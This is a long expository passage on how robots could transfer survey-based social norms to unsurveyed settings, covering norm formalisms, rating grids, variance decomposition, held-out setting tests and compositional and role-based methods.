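# Transferring surveyed social norms to settings no survey covered

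## What does a norm survey record, and what does it leave out?

Social norms are a group's mostly unwritten rules for how to act, such as how loudly to talk on a bus or whether to knock at a patient's door. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* describes them as rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden, and notes that some apply only to certain people. Robots that work among people need these rules in a form a program can use. One way to get them is to ask people about one setting at a time. A setting is a kind of place or occasion with its own expectations, such as a library or a job interview.

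Suppose a delivery robot's makers surveyed people about norms in libraries, clinics and kitchens, and its owner now sends it to a courthouse. The robot's software identifies the building correctly but has no stored norms for courthouses. The robot may need to keep silent, as in a library, or announce itself at a door, as in a clinic. Some of the stored norms probably hold in the courthouse and some probably don't, but nothing in the data marks which. The courthouse is an unsurveyed setting, meaning that nobody collected ratings or reported norms for it. Predicting its norms from data on other settings is called transfer, and how far transfer can go depends first on what the surveys recorded.

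### The parts of a norm

Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, define a norm as an instruction, within a community, to do or not do something in a given context. They add two conditions: enough members of the community follow the instruction, and enough of them demand it of one another. In symbols,

N := ⟨S, C, A, D_f, P⟩

where S is the community, C the context and A the action. D is a deontic operator (deontic logic is the logic of duty and permission), and its subscript f gives the force with which people demand the action or its omission. P is prevalence, the extent to which the community in fact obeys.

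The demand condition separates norms from habits. Many people take milk in their coffee, but they don't demand it of each other, so it is a widespread preference. Queueing at the counter is a norm because people do demand it. How strongly people demand a behavior and how many of them do it usually rise and fall together, but Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019) point out in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* that when norms change, people may keep demanding something that fewer and fewer of them do.

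"Context" is narrower than "setting". In the 2020 experiments, a context was a pictured scene plus the role a person plays in it, so a waitress and a customer in the same restaurant are in different contexts. In the 2019 paper, a context includes the space, the time, the type of event, who is present in what role, and the agent's own role.

The operator D comes in three kinds. A prescription directs people to do something, a prohibition rules something out, and a permission leaves the choice open. All three fit on one scale of force, from −1 for the strongest prohibitions through 0 for permissions to +1 for the strongest prescriptions. In four studies reported in *Graded Representations of Norm Strength*, Malle found that people agree on the relative strength of ordinary English terms for norms. They rank "frowned upon" below "unacceptable" and "unacceptable" below "forbidden", and they rank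 "called for" below "expected" and "expected" below "required". The terms are distinct enough to give five levels of prohibition and five of prescription.

A single prescription is enough for a robot to choose its next action, while prohibitions, which are endless, only rule actions out.

### Three ways to ask

Malle, Bello and Scheutz argue that watching people is not enough for a robot to learn norms. When people obey a prohibition, there is typically nothing to see, and a classroom observer who knew nothing about roles would conclude that the teacher was breaking the students' rules. So researchers ask people about norms, using three main procedures.

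One way to survey norms is free listing. In *Cognitive Properties of Norm Representations*, Malle, Austerweil and colleagues (2021) gave each respondent a role in one sentence ("You are a farm worker doing this"), then showed a picture of the scene with one of three questions below it: what are you supposed to do here, what are you allowed to do here, or what are you not allowed to do here. Respondents had up to 60 seconds to type as many answers as they could. Two coders merged answers that meant the same thing, such as "be quiet" and "don't talk", and the researchers ranked the resulting norms by the share of respondents who had written each one.

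Free listing brings in actions the researchers would not have thought of, but it also misses many norms. Few people will type every norm they hold within a minute, and they have little reason to list prohibitions on things nobody would consider doing. The 2021 paper gives the example of murder on a beach, which needs no explicit rule. A robot's planner does not rule out such actions on its own, so some of the prohibitions it most needs may be ones respondents never write down.

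The second procedure is yes/no recognition. The same researchers showed a scene and then 14 actions, one after another, each with a question such as "Are you supposed to do this here?" Seven were actions that people had often listed for that scene, and seven came from the lists for other scenes. The measure is the share of respondents who press the key for "yes". This procedure records norms that people accept but did not think to write down, though it requires a list of candidates beforehand.

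The third is the rating grid, which goes back to a 1974 study by Price and Bouffard. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a recent American version with 37 behaviours as rows and 15 settings as columns. Each of the 555 participants rated 10 behaviours in 5 settings, from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), and the mean rating in a cell stands for the norm.

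The grid is the most convenient of the three for transfer, because every setting has a rating for each behaviour on the same list, so settings can be compared directly. A setting left out of the grid has no ratings at all. The 15 settings include a bar, a bus, a church, an elevator and a job interview, but no library, clinic or kitchen.

The ratings leave out most of what a robot would be required to do. For *Appropriateness ratings of everyday behaviors in the United States*, Eriksson, Strimling and Vartanova (2023) drew up a list of 37 behaviours that a person could in principle do almost anywhere, and excluded those that are clearly obligatory. Laughing, reading and whistling qualify, but announcing oneself before entering a patient's room does not. A high rating also does not mean that a behaviour is required. Waving to a friend in one's own room has a mean rating of 7.72, but nobody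 has to do it. A designer can therefore learn a lot from the ratings about prohibitions and permissions, but very little about duties. The ratings also cover only what people think one should do, so they do not measure how common each behaviour is.

The grid also leaves out roles. Writing at a job interview has a mean rating of 4.94, near the middle of the scale. That one cell covers both an interviewer and a candidate taking notes, though people may judge the two quite differently.

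### From answers to a robot's norm base

The 2020 paper by Malle and colleagues describes how to put survey results into a machine. The designers first choose the community and the robot's job, such as a nurse assistant in a particular hospital. They then collect norms for the contexts the robot will meet, using free listing and recognition, and add what they learn from nursing manuals, training materials and interviews with the people concerned. The result is the Starting Norm Base, which its makers do not expect to be complete.

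One can picture a norm survey's results as a cube whose axes are contexts, actions and deontic force. Each filled cell is a norm, which attaches a force to one action in one context. The slice for one context is that context's norm set, and actions with no entry in it count as irrelevant in that context. To use a norm set, a robot has to work out which context it is in. Malle and colleagues suggest starting with a dozen or so broad contexts, such as a hallway, a break room and a patient room, which an image-recognition network could tell apart from photos or video.

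The robot then uses the slice to plan. Its planning is based on a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and seeks the sequence with the highest total reward. The robot receives a penalty for violating a prohibition or neglecting a prescription. It receives no reward for compliance, because otherwise it could accumulate reward for the many prohibitions it is not violating at any moment. It picks the plan that reaches its goal with the lowest total penalty for violated norms.

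If the robot enters an unsurveyed setting, such as a courthouse, its cube has no slice for that setting, so every action counts as irrelevant and none is penalized. Taken literally, the method yields a robot that does whatever reaches the goal fastest. It treats an empty slice as permission for any action, when the slice should only mean that no one was surveyed about that setting.

The second half of the method refines the norms through what Malle and colleagues call the Norm Learning Game. A person from the community describes a context to the robot, for instance that it is at the front desk with an order to take Ms. Jones her medication. The robot proposes a series of actions, and the person corrects the context (this is not the patient room), the set of norms (here you also have to ask the chief physician), or a norm's force (announcing yourself comes before going in). The result is the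 Refined Norm Base. Later rounds would move to virtual reality and then to a physical robot.

The 2020 paper reported that the idea had not yet been fully tested. *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback* (2022) later tested part of it with a simulated robot, which learned from teachers' instructions and evaluations to cross a grid world while keeping norm violations low. A grid world is very different from a hospital. The game also mostly adds detail to settings that are already covered. For example, the robot starts from "be quiet in a patient's room" and learns to answer when the patient asks a question and to announce itself when it brings medication.

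### What full coverage would cost

The obvious remedy is to survey more settings. Strimling and colleagues report about 40 ratings per cell, so adding a courthouse column to their grid would take 37 × 40 = 1,480 ratings, or only about 30 respondents giving 50 ratings each. A maker who knew every setting the robot would enter could pay to survey them all.

The number of ratings needed grows because a context includes people's roles, who else is present and the community, as well as the place. The whole grid has 37 × 15 = 555 cells, which takes 22,200 ratings at 40 per cell. Distinguishing four roles in each setting raises the total to 88,800. Malle and colleagues also treat a patient's room with the patient alone, with a doctor there and with a visitor there as three variants, each with some norms of its own. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson,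 Strimling and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies that covered 150 norms.

| What the survey covers | Cells | Ratings, at 40 a cell | Respondents, at 50 ratings each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 behaviours in 15 settings | 555 | 22,200 | 444 |
| The same, with four roles per setting | 2,220 | 88,800 | 1,776 |
| The same, with three variants of who is present | 6,660 | 266,400 | 5,328 |
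| The same, in 90 societies | 599,400 | 23,976,000 | 479,520 |

A sensible designer would skip many of these cells because they would be pointless. But the table also fixes the number of settings at 15. The 2021 study by Malle and colleagues started from a list of 40 everyday places, kept only public ones, and used eight.

Asking fewer people per cell makes a survey cheaper but less precise. With about 40 ratings a cell, the median standard error in the American grid was 0.32 points. Standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of ratings, so ten ratings a cell would cut the cost to a quarter but double the error to roughly 0.64, which starts to blur the difference between a mildly unwelcome behaviour and a neutral one. Survey results also go out of date. Eriksson and colleagues compared their data with ratings from twenty years earlier and found that norms had become more permissive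 overall but less permissive for the most vulgar and inconsiderate behaviours.

Some cells will always be missing, and a robot that goes where its owner sends it will run into them. There are five main ways to fill them in. First, a designer can assemble a setting's norms from its roles and objects, so that a courthouse with a reception desk takes on what people expect at reception desks. Second, the designer can borrow ratings from similar surveyed settings. Third, a setting can inherit norms through a taxonomy of places, so that the courthouse gets whatever holds for public buildings in general unless something more specific overrides it. Fourth, a knowledge base, a stored collection of statements that a program can look up or learn from, may already contain a suitable rule. For *NormBank* (2023), annotators wrote down the circumstances in which a behaviour in a given setting is expected,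 okay or unexpected. Fifth, a language model, an AI system trained on text, can estimate the rating people would give. Strimling and colleagues had several models do this for all 555 cells of the American grid, which people had already rated.

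## Does a norm belong to the behaviour, the setting or the pairing?

All these routes assume that some part of a norm stays the same from one setting to the next. If people found shouting equally rude everywhere, the norm against it would belong to the behaviour, and a robot could apply it unchanged in the courthouse. If people were equally strict about every behaviour in a courthouse, the norm would belong to the setting, and the robot would need only one number for how strict they were. A norm that belongs to the pairing is harder to transfer. People may welcome reading in a library and resent it at a family dinner, and the robot could not predict that from either the average opinion of reading or the average strictness at family dinners.

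### Four terms in one rating

A behaviour-setting grid, with a mean appropriateness rating in every cell, lets a researcher measure how much of each there is. Two-way analysis of variance writes each cell as a sum:

rating = grand mean + behaviour effect + setting effect + interaction

The grand mean is the average of all the cells. A behaviour's effect is its average over the settings minus the grand mean, and a setting's effect is its average over the behaviours minus the grand mean. Few behaviours are acceptable in settings with a low average, which researchers call high-constraint settings. The interaction is the cell's value minus the grand mean, the behaviour's effect and the setting's effect.

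Take an invented grid with three behaviours and two settings, on the 0–9 scale.

| | Library | Park | Behaviour average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Eating | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Reading | 9 | 8 | 8.5 |
| Setting average | 4.33 | 8 | 6.17 |

Reading averages 8.5 against a grand mean of 6.17, so its effect is +2.33. The library averages 4.33, so its effect is −1.83. Without an interaction, reading in the library would have a rating of 6.17 + 2.33 − 1.83 = 6.67. People rate it 9, so the interaction is +2.33. The library is restrictive overall, but not for reading. For talking in the library, the same calculation gives 3.17, but the actual rating is 2, so the interaction is −1.17. Across the six cells, behaviour effects account for 31% of the variation, setting effects for 38% and interactions for 31%.

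For reading in the park, the first three terms add up to 10.33, which is above the top of the scale. In a setting where nearly every behaviour is acceptable, ratings bunch near the top and differ less between behaviours than they usually do. So part of the interaction in any real grid comes from the limits of the scale, not from the particular pairing.

For a courthouse that nobody has rated, a designer still has the grand mean and the behaviour effects from the other settings. Together they give 5 for talking, 5 for eating and 8.5 for reading. The courthouse's setting effect and interactions are missing.

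A setting has one setting effect but a separate interaction with each behaviour, so the setting effect takes far fewer ratings to estimate. The American grid's standard error of 0.32 at 40 ratings a cell implies that individual ratings have a standard deviation of about 2 points around their cell's mean. If 37 people each rated a different behaviour in a courthouse, the average of their answers would have a standard error of roughly 0.33. Estimating the interactions would take the full column of 1,480 ratings, 40 for each behaviour.

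### How much sits in each term

Price and Bouffard made the first grid in *Behavioral appropriateness and situational constraint as dimensions of social behavior* (1974). They took 15 behaviours from diaries that students kept for a day, and 52 undergraduates judged how appropriate each behaviour was in each of 15 settings. Behaviours, settings and interactions each contributed a substantial proportion of the variance in the judgments. Price and Bouffard called a behaviour's average rating its behavioural appropriateness and a setting's average rating its situational constraint. In a second study, with 42 new participants and other methods of measurement, they found initial evidence that the two averages measure what they are supposed to.

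So a norm belongs partly to the behaviour, partly to the setting and partly to the pairing. The substantial interaction between behaviour and setting is a problem for a robot, because a behaviour's average plus a setting's strictness will leave a good deal unexplained. But the interaction has some pattern. *The Taxonomic Classification of Behaviors and Situations* (1974) reported that certain clusters of behaviours were appropriate only in certain clusters of settings.

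Price and Bouffard regarded a behaviour's average rating across settings as a property of the behaviour. That would be wrong if the average depended heavily on which settings the researchers chose. Eriksson and colleagues tested this in a 2023 American study. They split the 15 settings at random into groups of seven and eight, averaged each behaviour's ratings within each group, and correlated the two lists of 37 averages. Four such splits gave correlations between 0.83 and 0.92. They then ran 100 random splits, and none fell below 0.71, the threshold they had fixed in advance. The averages also barely depended on who did the rating, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 between men and women, older and younger people, graduates and non-graduates, and liberals and conservatives.

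The averages run from 0.71 for fighting and 1.36 for spitting to 7.11 for waving to a friend and 7.70 for drinking water. A robot's designer can infer a good deal from those extremes about what is acceptable in a courthouse. Averages near the middle, such as 4.08 for talking on the phone and 4.43 for kissing, are less helpful because they may mean that people are lukewarm about a behaviour everywhere, or that they accept it in half the settings and detest it in the rest.

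Part of this stability is a selection effect, because the grid excluded behaviours tied to one kind of place. Measuring how stable norms are without that filter requires letting people name the norms themselves.

### What happens when norms move between scenes

In 2021, Malle and colleagues measured how much norms overlap between settings, using pictures of eight scenes: a vegetable harvest, a jogging path, a restaurant, a public restroom, a cave, a beach, a boardroom and a library. In the free-listing experiment, 119 people each named norms of one type for four of the scenes. For each scene and norm type, the researchers then counted how many of the ten most-listed norms were also in the top ten for any other scene.

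Of the 80 top prescriptions, 70 (87.5%) appeared in only one scene, and the other ten were five norms that each appeared in two scenes. Permissions were similar, with 82.5% appearing in only one scene. Among the 80 top prohibitions, only 39 (48.8%) appeared in only one scene. A follow-up with 120 people per norm type replaced "not allowed" with "forbidden" and again found that prohibitions were less specific to their scenes.

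A norm missing from a scene's list may still hold there, and the yes/no recognition experiment can show whether it does. The researchers call actions from a scene's own list "local" and actions from other scenes' lists "nonlocal". The answers about nonlocal actions are the closest thing in this literature to a test of whether people accept a norm copied from one scene to another.

| Norm type | Top-ten norms unique to one scene | "Yes" to local actions | "Yes" to nonlocal actions |
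|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 87.5% | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Permissions | 82.5% | 0.98 | 0.65 |
| Prohibitions | 48.8% | 0.83 | 0.68 |

Respondents accepted copied prescriptions about half the time and copied prohibitions about two thirds of the time, not far below the 0.83 for prohibitions in their original scenes. These rates average over both respondents and actions. The 0.51 acceptance rate for copied prescriptions could mean that everyone accepted the same half of them, or that respondents split evenly on each one, and a designer would want to treat those cases very differently.

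The researchers left out some nonlocal actions that nobody would consider outside their own scene, such as checking out books in a public restroom. A robot that blindly copied a library's prescriptions would include those, so its success rate would probably be lower than 0.51. The researchers also left out actions that respondents might confuse with a local norm. Some of those might have been accepted, so including them could raise the rate.

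The figure for prohibitions may mean that prohibitions really do hold in more places, so people are right to accept ones copied from other scenes. Malle and colleagues prefer the explanation that people have trouble telling which prohibitions go with which scene. They point to d′, a signal detection measure of how well people's "yes" answers separate local from nonlocal actions, regardless of how readily they say yes in general. It averaged 1.44 for prescriptions and 0.50 for prohibitions, where zero would mean no separation.

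That argument is weaker than it looks, because we would expect a low d′ on either reading. If a prohibition from the library also holds in the boardroom, the correct answer is "yes", and each correct "yes" lowers d′. The response times are better evidence for the researchers' view. People took 1,087 milliseconds on average to accept a local prescription and 1,522 to accept a local prohibition, as though the scene brought its prescriptions to mind immediately while people had to recall each prohibition when asked. Both readings are probably partly true, and a designer shouldn't take 0.68 as the share of prohibitions that transfer.

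Even so, copying prohibitions is safer than copying prescriptions, and the acceptance rates are only part of the reason. A robot that wrongly copies a prohibition fails to do something it could have done, while one that wrongly copies a prescription does something in front of people that they find odd or objectionable. The first error is usually less serious, though a robot that brings "don't talk" from the library to the courthouse's information desk will ignore the people it's there to help.

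Malle and colleagues warn that their eight scenes may not represent settings in general. They chose distinct scenes, and they write that overall specificity "may have been lower" than it would be across eight different eating establishments. The opposite seems more likely, because eight restaurants would share many norms while a cave and a boardroom share few, so choosing distinct scenes should raise the proportion of unique norms. If so, 87.5% is an overestimate for similar settings, and a prescription copied from one restaurant to another should do much better than 0.51. They add that formal and informal restaurants still have different sets of norms.

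### Why people object

Researchers can try to explain the interaction by asking people what they find wrong with a behaviour in a place. The largest attempt is the Global Study of Everyday Norms, a survey of 90 societies that Eriksson and colleagues published in 2025. It covered 15 behaviours in 10 settings, including a funeral, a library, a workplace, a bus and a party. Participants rated random subsets of the 150 pairs on a six-point scale, which the researchers recoded to run from −2.5 to +2.5. On average, about 54 people rated each pair in each society.

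Other random subsets of participants judged what the main problem with a pair would be for someone who disapproves. They could choose that the behaviour is vulgar, that it is inconsiderate, that it lacks sense, that no one would disapprove, or something else. Each pair received about 326 answers, and its score for a concern is the proportion of respondents who chose that concern. Respondents generally considered kissing in a job interview vulgar, laughing out loud in a library inconsiderate, and reading a newspaper at the movies senseless.

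The researchers then applied the same two-way analysis to the concern scores to work out how much each concern depends on the setting. The share of variance that the behaviour alone did not explain was 9% for vulgarity, 60% for inconsiderateness and 79% for lacking sense. Cursing is about as vulgar on a bus as at a party, but whether singing is inconsiderate depends much more on who is nearby and what they are trying to do.

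Concerns also track the ratings closely. Across the 15 behaviours, the sum of the vulgarity and inconsiderateness scores explains 72% of the variance in average ratings. For the second analysis, the researchers subtracted each behaviour's average from its ratings in the ten settings. The remainder is the setting effect plus the interaction, the two terms a designer lacks for an unsurveyed setting. The setting-specific part of inconsiderateness and lacking sense explains 89% of the variance in this remainder.

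The figure includes the setting effect, so it doesn't show how much of the interaction alone the concerns explain. It also overstates how much the concerns explain. Respondents could answer "no one would disapprove", so few name any concern for a pair that everybody accepts, while nearly all name one for a pair that everybody rejects. The sum of two concern scores is therefore partly a second measurement of disapproval, and one would expect it to correlate strongly with the first. The concerns add information about the kind of disapproval, which a designer could reason about.

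The 2023 American study addressed the same question by asking participants to rate how loud, aggressive, space-consuming and pleasurable each behaviour is, with no setting mentioned. The first three qualities can bother bystanders, an effect economists call a negative externality, and the fourth benefits the person doing the behaviour. An index that averages all four ratings, with the first three reversed, explained 62% of the variance in the 37 behaviour averages.

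Eriksson and colleagues describe these qualities as belonging to the behaviour, so they bear on the behaviour effect, which a designer already has for any behaviour on the list. They are useful for transfer when the survey left out a behaviour, such as humming or juggling. Someone could have people rate how loud and space-consuming it is and predict its average from those ratings. The qualities don't provide estimates for a setting the survey left out, and even their predictions for behaviours can be wrong. On the 2023 index, doing a jigsaw puzzle scores 3.79 and talking 3.50, so the puzzle should be more acceptable, but the actual averages are 3.00 for the puzzle and 7.06 for talking. Doing a jigsaw puzzle in an elevator or at a job interview harms nobody but makes no sense there, and the index doesn't measure whether a behaviour makes sense in a setting.

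### Can a designer work out the concerns without asking?

If concerns explain the missing terms, a designer might try to infer the courthouse's concerns and compute its ratings from them. Vulgarity is easy to infer because only 9% of its variance depends on the setting, so a behaviour's average vulgarity in other settings is nearly always a good enough estimate.

Inconsiderateness is harder to transfer to a new setting, though not impossible. Eriksson and colleagues argue in the 2023 paper that loudness bothers bystanders when they are busy with something else or want quiet. This suggests that a loud behaviour is inconsiderate to the extent that people nearby need to listen or concentrate. A designer who knows that people in a courtroom are listening to testimony can predict that humming there will bother them, and that it probably won't bother people in the courthouse parking lot. This requires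 some knowledge of the new setting, such as who is there and what they are doing, but not a survey.

Of the reasons a behaviour can be inappropriate, lacking sense depends most on the setting and is the hardest to derive. Reading a newspaper at the movies is senseless because the room is dark and people have paid to watch something. To work that out, a program needs to know what cinemas and newspapers are for, and a grid of ratings doesn't contain that information.

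Neither the 2023 study nor the 2025 one tests such a rule on a setting whose concerns nobody had rated. In the Global Study, every pair with a predicted rating also had a concern score from people asked about that pair. Asking what's wrong with a behaviour in a courthouse takes about as much work as asking how appropriate it is there, so in these studies concerns explain existing ratings but don't yet remove the need for a survey.

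People in very different societies mostly agree on what is objectionable about a given behaviour in a given setting, but they differ in how much it matters to them. Eriksson and colleagues divided the societies in two by what they call individualistic morality, the priority that people give to care, fairness and liberty over loyalty, authority and purity. Across the 150 pairs of behaviour and setting, the two halves' concern scores correlated at 0.96 for vulgarity, 0.92 for inconsiderateness and 0.88 for lacking sense.

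*Same flavours, different taste buds* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a formula, the Moral Flavours Model. It predicts a society's norm from how much concern a behaviour evokes, which type of concern it is, and how sensitive that society is to each type. The model predicts 88% of the variance in everyday norms across the 150 pairs and 90 societies, and 76% across 19 contentious behaviours, such as euthanasia, in 42 societies. This is a strong result for transferring norms between countries. To predict norms in a courthouse, the model would still need data on the concerns that behaviours evoke there, but a designer might collect those data in one country and use them in many.

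The researchers conclude that everyday norms vary far more across situations than across societies. In *How we Mapped the Unwritten Rules of Human Behavior Across 90 Societies*, their account for general readers, they say that the agreement between societies surprised them. The differences between societies are partly predictable. A one-point rise in a society's individualistic morality score goes with a rise of 0.28 in its ratings overall. These scores ran from −1.9 in Ethiopia to 1.3 in Sweden, so the model predicts a gap of about 0.9 points between the two countries' ratings, on a scale five points long.

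### Ratings get old

Because norms drift, a designer relying on an old grid needs to know which terms change. The Global Study repeated 12 behaviours and all ten settings from a survey that Gelfand and colleagues carried out between 2000 and 2003. Across the 22 societies in the main comparison, ratings rose by only 0.03 points overall on the recoded scale. Ratings of individual behaviours changed more. Crying rose by 0.56 points and became more acceptable in all 22 societies, while listening to music on headphones rose by 0.48. Flirting fell by 0.34 and arguing by 0.31.

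Most of the systematic change was in how people rate a behaviour wherever it happens. The researchers also estimated a small change (0.04) in norms for behaviours that are inconsiderate only in particular settings, but it reversed when they dropped participants who failed an attention check.

The 2023 study also compared its ratings with Price and Bouffard's from 1974 for the 14 behaviours that both studies used. Americans now rate most of them somewhat lower, with the largest drops for fighting and arguing. The index of positive and negative effects explains 64% of the variation in how much the ratings changed, and almost all of that comes from the negative effects on bystanders. Fourteen behaviours is a small sample, and the 1974 raters were all students.

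This is fairly good news for transfer. If drift mostly shifts whole rows, a designer can update an old grid by having people re-rate each behaviour in a few settings and moving the rest of its row by the same amount. A grid from 2003 would have been wrong about crying, but in much the same way in most settings.

### The held-out setting test

A held-out setting test uses existing ratings to check how well a method can predict norms in settings no survey covered. A researcher takes a grid of behaviours and settings that people have already rated, hides all the ratings for one setting, has the method predict them from the other settings and any other information it is allowed to use, and compares the predictions with the hidden ratings. The researcher repeats this for every setting in the grid.

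Hiding a setting's whole column is essential. If the researcher hides scattered cells instead, the method can use the setting's remaining cells to estimate how strict the place is. A robot at an unsurveyed courthouse has no such cells, so a score on scattered cells would overstate how well the method works there.

The simplest prediction for an unsurveyed setting is each behaviour's average over the surveyed settings, which is all the additive model still provides. For a courthouse, this means predicting that people will feel about each behaviour as people generally do, and any serious method has to beat this baseline.

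Suppose people in the invented grid rate talking in the courthouse 3, eating 1 and reading 6. The baseline predicted 5, 5 and 8.5, so it missed by 2, 4 and 2.5 points. The root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared miss, is 2.96. Nearly all of this error arises because the courthouse is on average 2.83 points stricter than the baseline predicted. Lowering every prediction by 2.83 reduces the error to 0.85, which is the part due to interactions.

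The baseline's predictions have a high correlation with the actual courthouse ratings (0.92) because correlation ignores a shift that is the same for every behaviour. But a robot that relied on these predictions would treat eating in the courthouse as unremarkable, with a rating of 5, when people consider it close to unacceptable. A test should report the error in points next to any correlation.

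How good is the baseline on real data? The split-half correlations from the 2023 study allow a rough estimate. Write V for the variance of the behaviour effects and W for the variance of the interactions, with sampling noise counted in W. Averaging over n settings shrinks W to W/n, so two averages over seven and eight settings should correlate at

V / √((V + W/7)(V + W/8))

This equals 0.92 when W is about 0.65 times V, and 0.83 when W is about 1.5 times V. So the interactions in the American grid vary roughly as much as the behaviour effects do, a fact the high correlations hide because averaging over seven or eight settings cancels most of the interaction. A robot entering a courthouse faces one setting, where nothing cancels. The expected correlation between one hidden setting and the average of the other 14 is

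V / √((V + W)(V + W/14))

which comes to 0.76 for the smaller value of W and 0.60 for the larger. The 37 behaviour averages have a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, and from this one can also estimate the error. Even if somebody told the baseline exactly how strict the hidden setting was, it would typically miss by 1.3 to 2 points on the 0–9 scale. Without that information it would miss by more.

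The estimate assumes that interactions are equally large in every setting and unrelated from one setting to another. The second assumption is false for settings like a classroom and a church, where people expect similar quiet. A method that uses such similarities could do better than the baseline, and the size of the interactions shows how much improvement is possible.

Even a perfect prediction would probably miss the hidden ratings by about 0.3 points, given the standard error that Strimling and colleagues report. On this grid, a method whose only information about the new setting is how strict it is should miss by between 1.3 and 2 points, and a useful method must have a much smaller error. Researchers have already scored language models on such grids, and *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) collected ratings from four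 of them for each society.

Fifteen settings give only fifteen trials, and the settings are not a random sample of the places a robot might go. The 2023 study took them from Price and Bouffard, whose list includes a classroom, a dormitory lounge and a football game. American students know these places well. A method that does well on them might do worse in a courthouse, where most people have spent little time and may be unsure of the norms.

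## Can a new setting's norms be built from its roles and objects?

The compositional method describes a setting by its features: the roles people play there, the objects, the activity under way, who is present and who owns what. From surveyed settings, a designer estimates how much each feature raises or lowers the rating of each behaviour, then adds up the contributions for the new mix. A courthouse may be new to a robot, for example, but surveys of other places may well have covered most of what is in it, such as a reception desk, people waiting, closed doors and a cafeteria.

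The additive model of behaviour and setting gave each setting one effect, which was the same for every behaviour. When settings are described by features, each feature can have a different effect on each behaviour's rating, so the sum of these effects can capture some of the interaction between behaviour and setting. It still leaves out interactions between features, where two features together change a rating by more or less than the sum of their separate effects.

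### A hospital library

Suppose people have rated two robot behaviours in an office, a town library and a hospital ward, on the 0–9 scale, and nobody has rated anything in a hospital library. To keep things simple, say that the town library differs from the office only in its bookshelves and the readers around them, and the ward only in its patients. The contribution of bookshelves is then the library rating minus the office rating, and the contribution of patients is the ward rating minus the office rating. The prediction for the hospital library is the office rating plus both contributions. These ratings are invented:

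| Behaviour | Office | Town library | Ward | Bookshelves | Patients | Predicted, hospital library |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuuming near seated people | 5 | 2 | 3 | −3 | −2 | 0 |
| Asking a seated person whether they need help | 5 | 3 | 8 | −2 | +3 | 6 |

Both features lower the rating for vacuuming. Zero is probably too low, because readers and patients both object to the noise, and a room with both isn't necessarily twice as sensitive to it. But if the true rating is 1.5, the robot is still right not to vacuum. When features change a rating in the same direction, a designer can get the size of the sum wrong without much harm.

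For asking whether someone needs help, the features conflict, and the sum is a mildly approving 6. People might rate the question 2 if patients go to the library to get away from staff who ask how they are, or 8 if patients expect staff to check on them anywhere in the building. None of the three surveyed settings has a patient among bookshelves, so we can't tell from their ratings which is right. A 6 made of +3 and −2 deserves less trust than a 6 made of two contributions near zero, so it's worth storing the contributions as well as the sum.

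Some norms may have no counterpart in any of the three settings. Suppose the robot calls out the title of a reserved book when the book is ready to collect. In a town library, people in the queue learn very little from this, but in a hospital a title about chemotherapy may reveal a diagnosis. The ward ratings don't help, because patients on a ward don't queue for reserved books.

Composition also adds noise. The American grid has a standard error of 0.32 points per cell, so a prediction made from three cells has a standard error of 0.32 × √3, or about 0.55, even if the features don't interact.

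### Norms written for roles

A designer can also skip the numbers and write norms about roles directly. NormBank's annotators did some of this by including people's roles in the circumstances of a rule. Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2019), in *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)*, went further and left the place out of the norm. They define an institution as a set of roles, actions, artefacts (the objects involved) and norms that mention only those. Their store institution has one role (buyer), two actions (get goods, pay), two artefacts (goods, pay place) and three norms. The buyer must get the goods and not some other object, must pay at the pay place, and must get the goods before paying.

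The designer applies the institution to a particular setting by writing a grounding, a list that links each abstract term to something concrete. In the paper's simulated shop, the buyer is a robot called Robby, "get goods" is its picking behaviour, "pay" is a wireless money transfer and the goods are a pack of batteries. A program then checks the record of what Robby did against each norm and marks the norm as fulfilled, violated or neither. Robby learns by trial and error and receives a reward of 1 when it has fulfilled every norm.

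Abstraction makes transfer possible. The learning program receives information about "the goods" and "the pay place" instead of the batteries and the cash register, and only a minimal signal that the other objects exist. This cuts its input from 162 numbers to 39. In a shop with 13 items, ordinary learning failed in almost all of ten trials, while learning with the abstract input came close to the best possible behaviour in almost all.

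Tomic and colleagues tested two transfers. They first changed the grounding of "goods" from the batteries to a drill, and the robot, Robby, found the drill and went to the cash register to pay. They then moved the policy to a simulated factory yard, where a robot called Forky has to lift boxes off a conveyor belt and drop them at a disposal hatch. Forky takes the role of buyer, lifting a box counts as getting the goods, and leaving it at the hatch counts as paying. Forky moves at half Robby's speed, the yard is larger, and the boxes move and are sometimes absent. The shop policy worked in most episodes with no further training. Another 200,000 steps of training didn't improve it, and a robot that started from scratch made no progress in 4 million steps.

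The drill was a new object in a known setting. The factory was new for the robot's movements but hardly new for its norms, because the researchers wrote the grounding themselves and chose a task with the same order of steps as shopping. They call the two domains "normatively-equivalent", which assumes what a designer needs to find out. Nobody asked factory workers what they expect of a robot that handles boxes. The experiment does support the narrower claim that once a designer has decided the courthouse cafeteria works like a shop, and has specified what counts as the goods and the place to pay, the robot doesn't have to relearn how to buy things.

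The framework also applies only one institution at a time. Tomic and colleagues point out that the store institution doesn't include norms against bumping into people or making too much noise, which shoppers also have to follow. They leave combining institutions to future work, though a hospital library would need the norms of both a library and a ward.

### Norms attached to owned objects

Ownership norms look like good candidates for transfer because they can be stated without mentioning a place. *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (Tan, Brawer and Scassellati, 2018) describes a robot that learns such norms as short rules. For example, "forbid trash if ownedBy any" means that the robot must not throw away anything that anyone owns. The robot stores the probability that each person owns each object. If it assigns a 75% probability to Alexis owning a wallet, it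 assigns the same probability to throwing the wallet away being forbidden.

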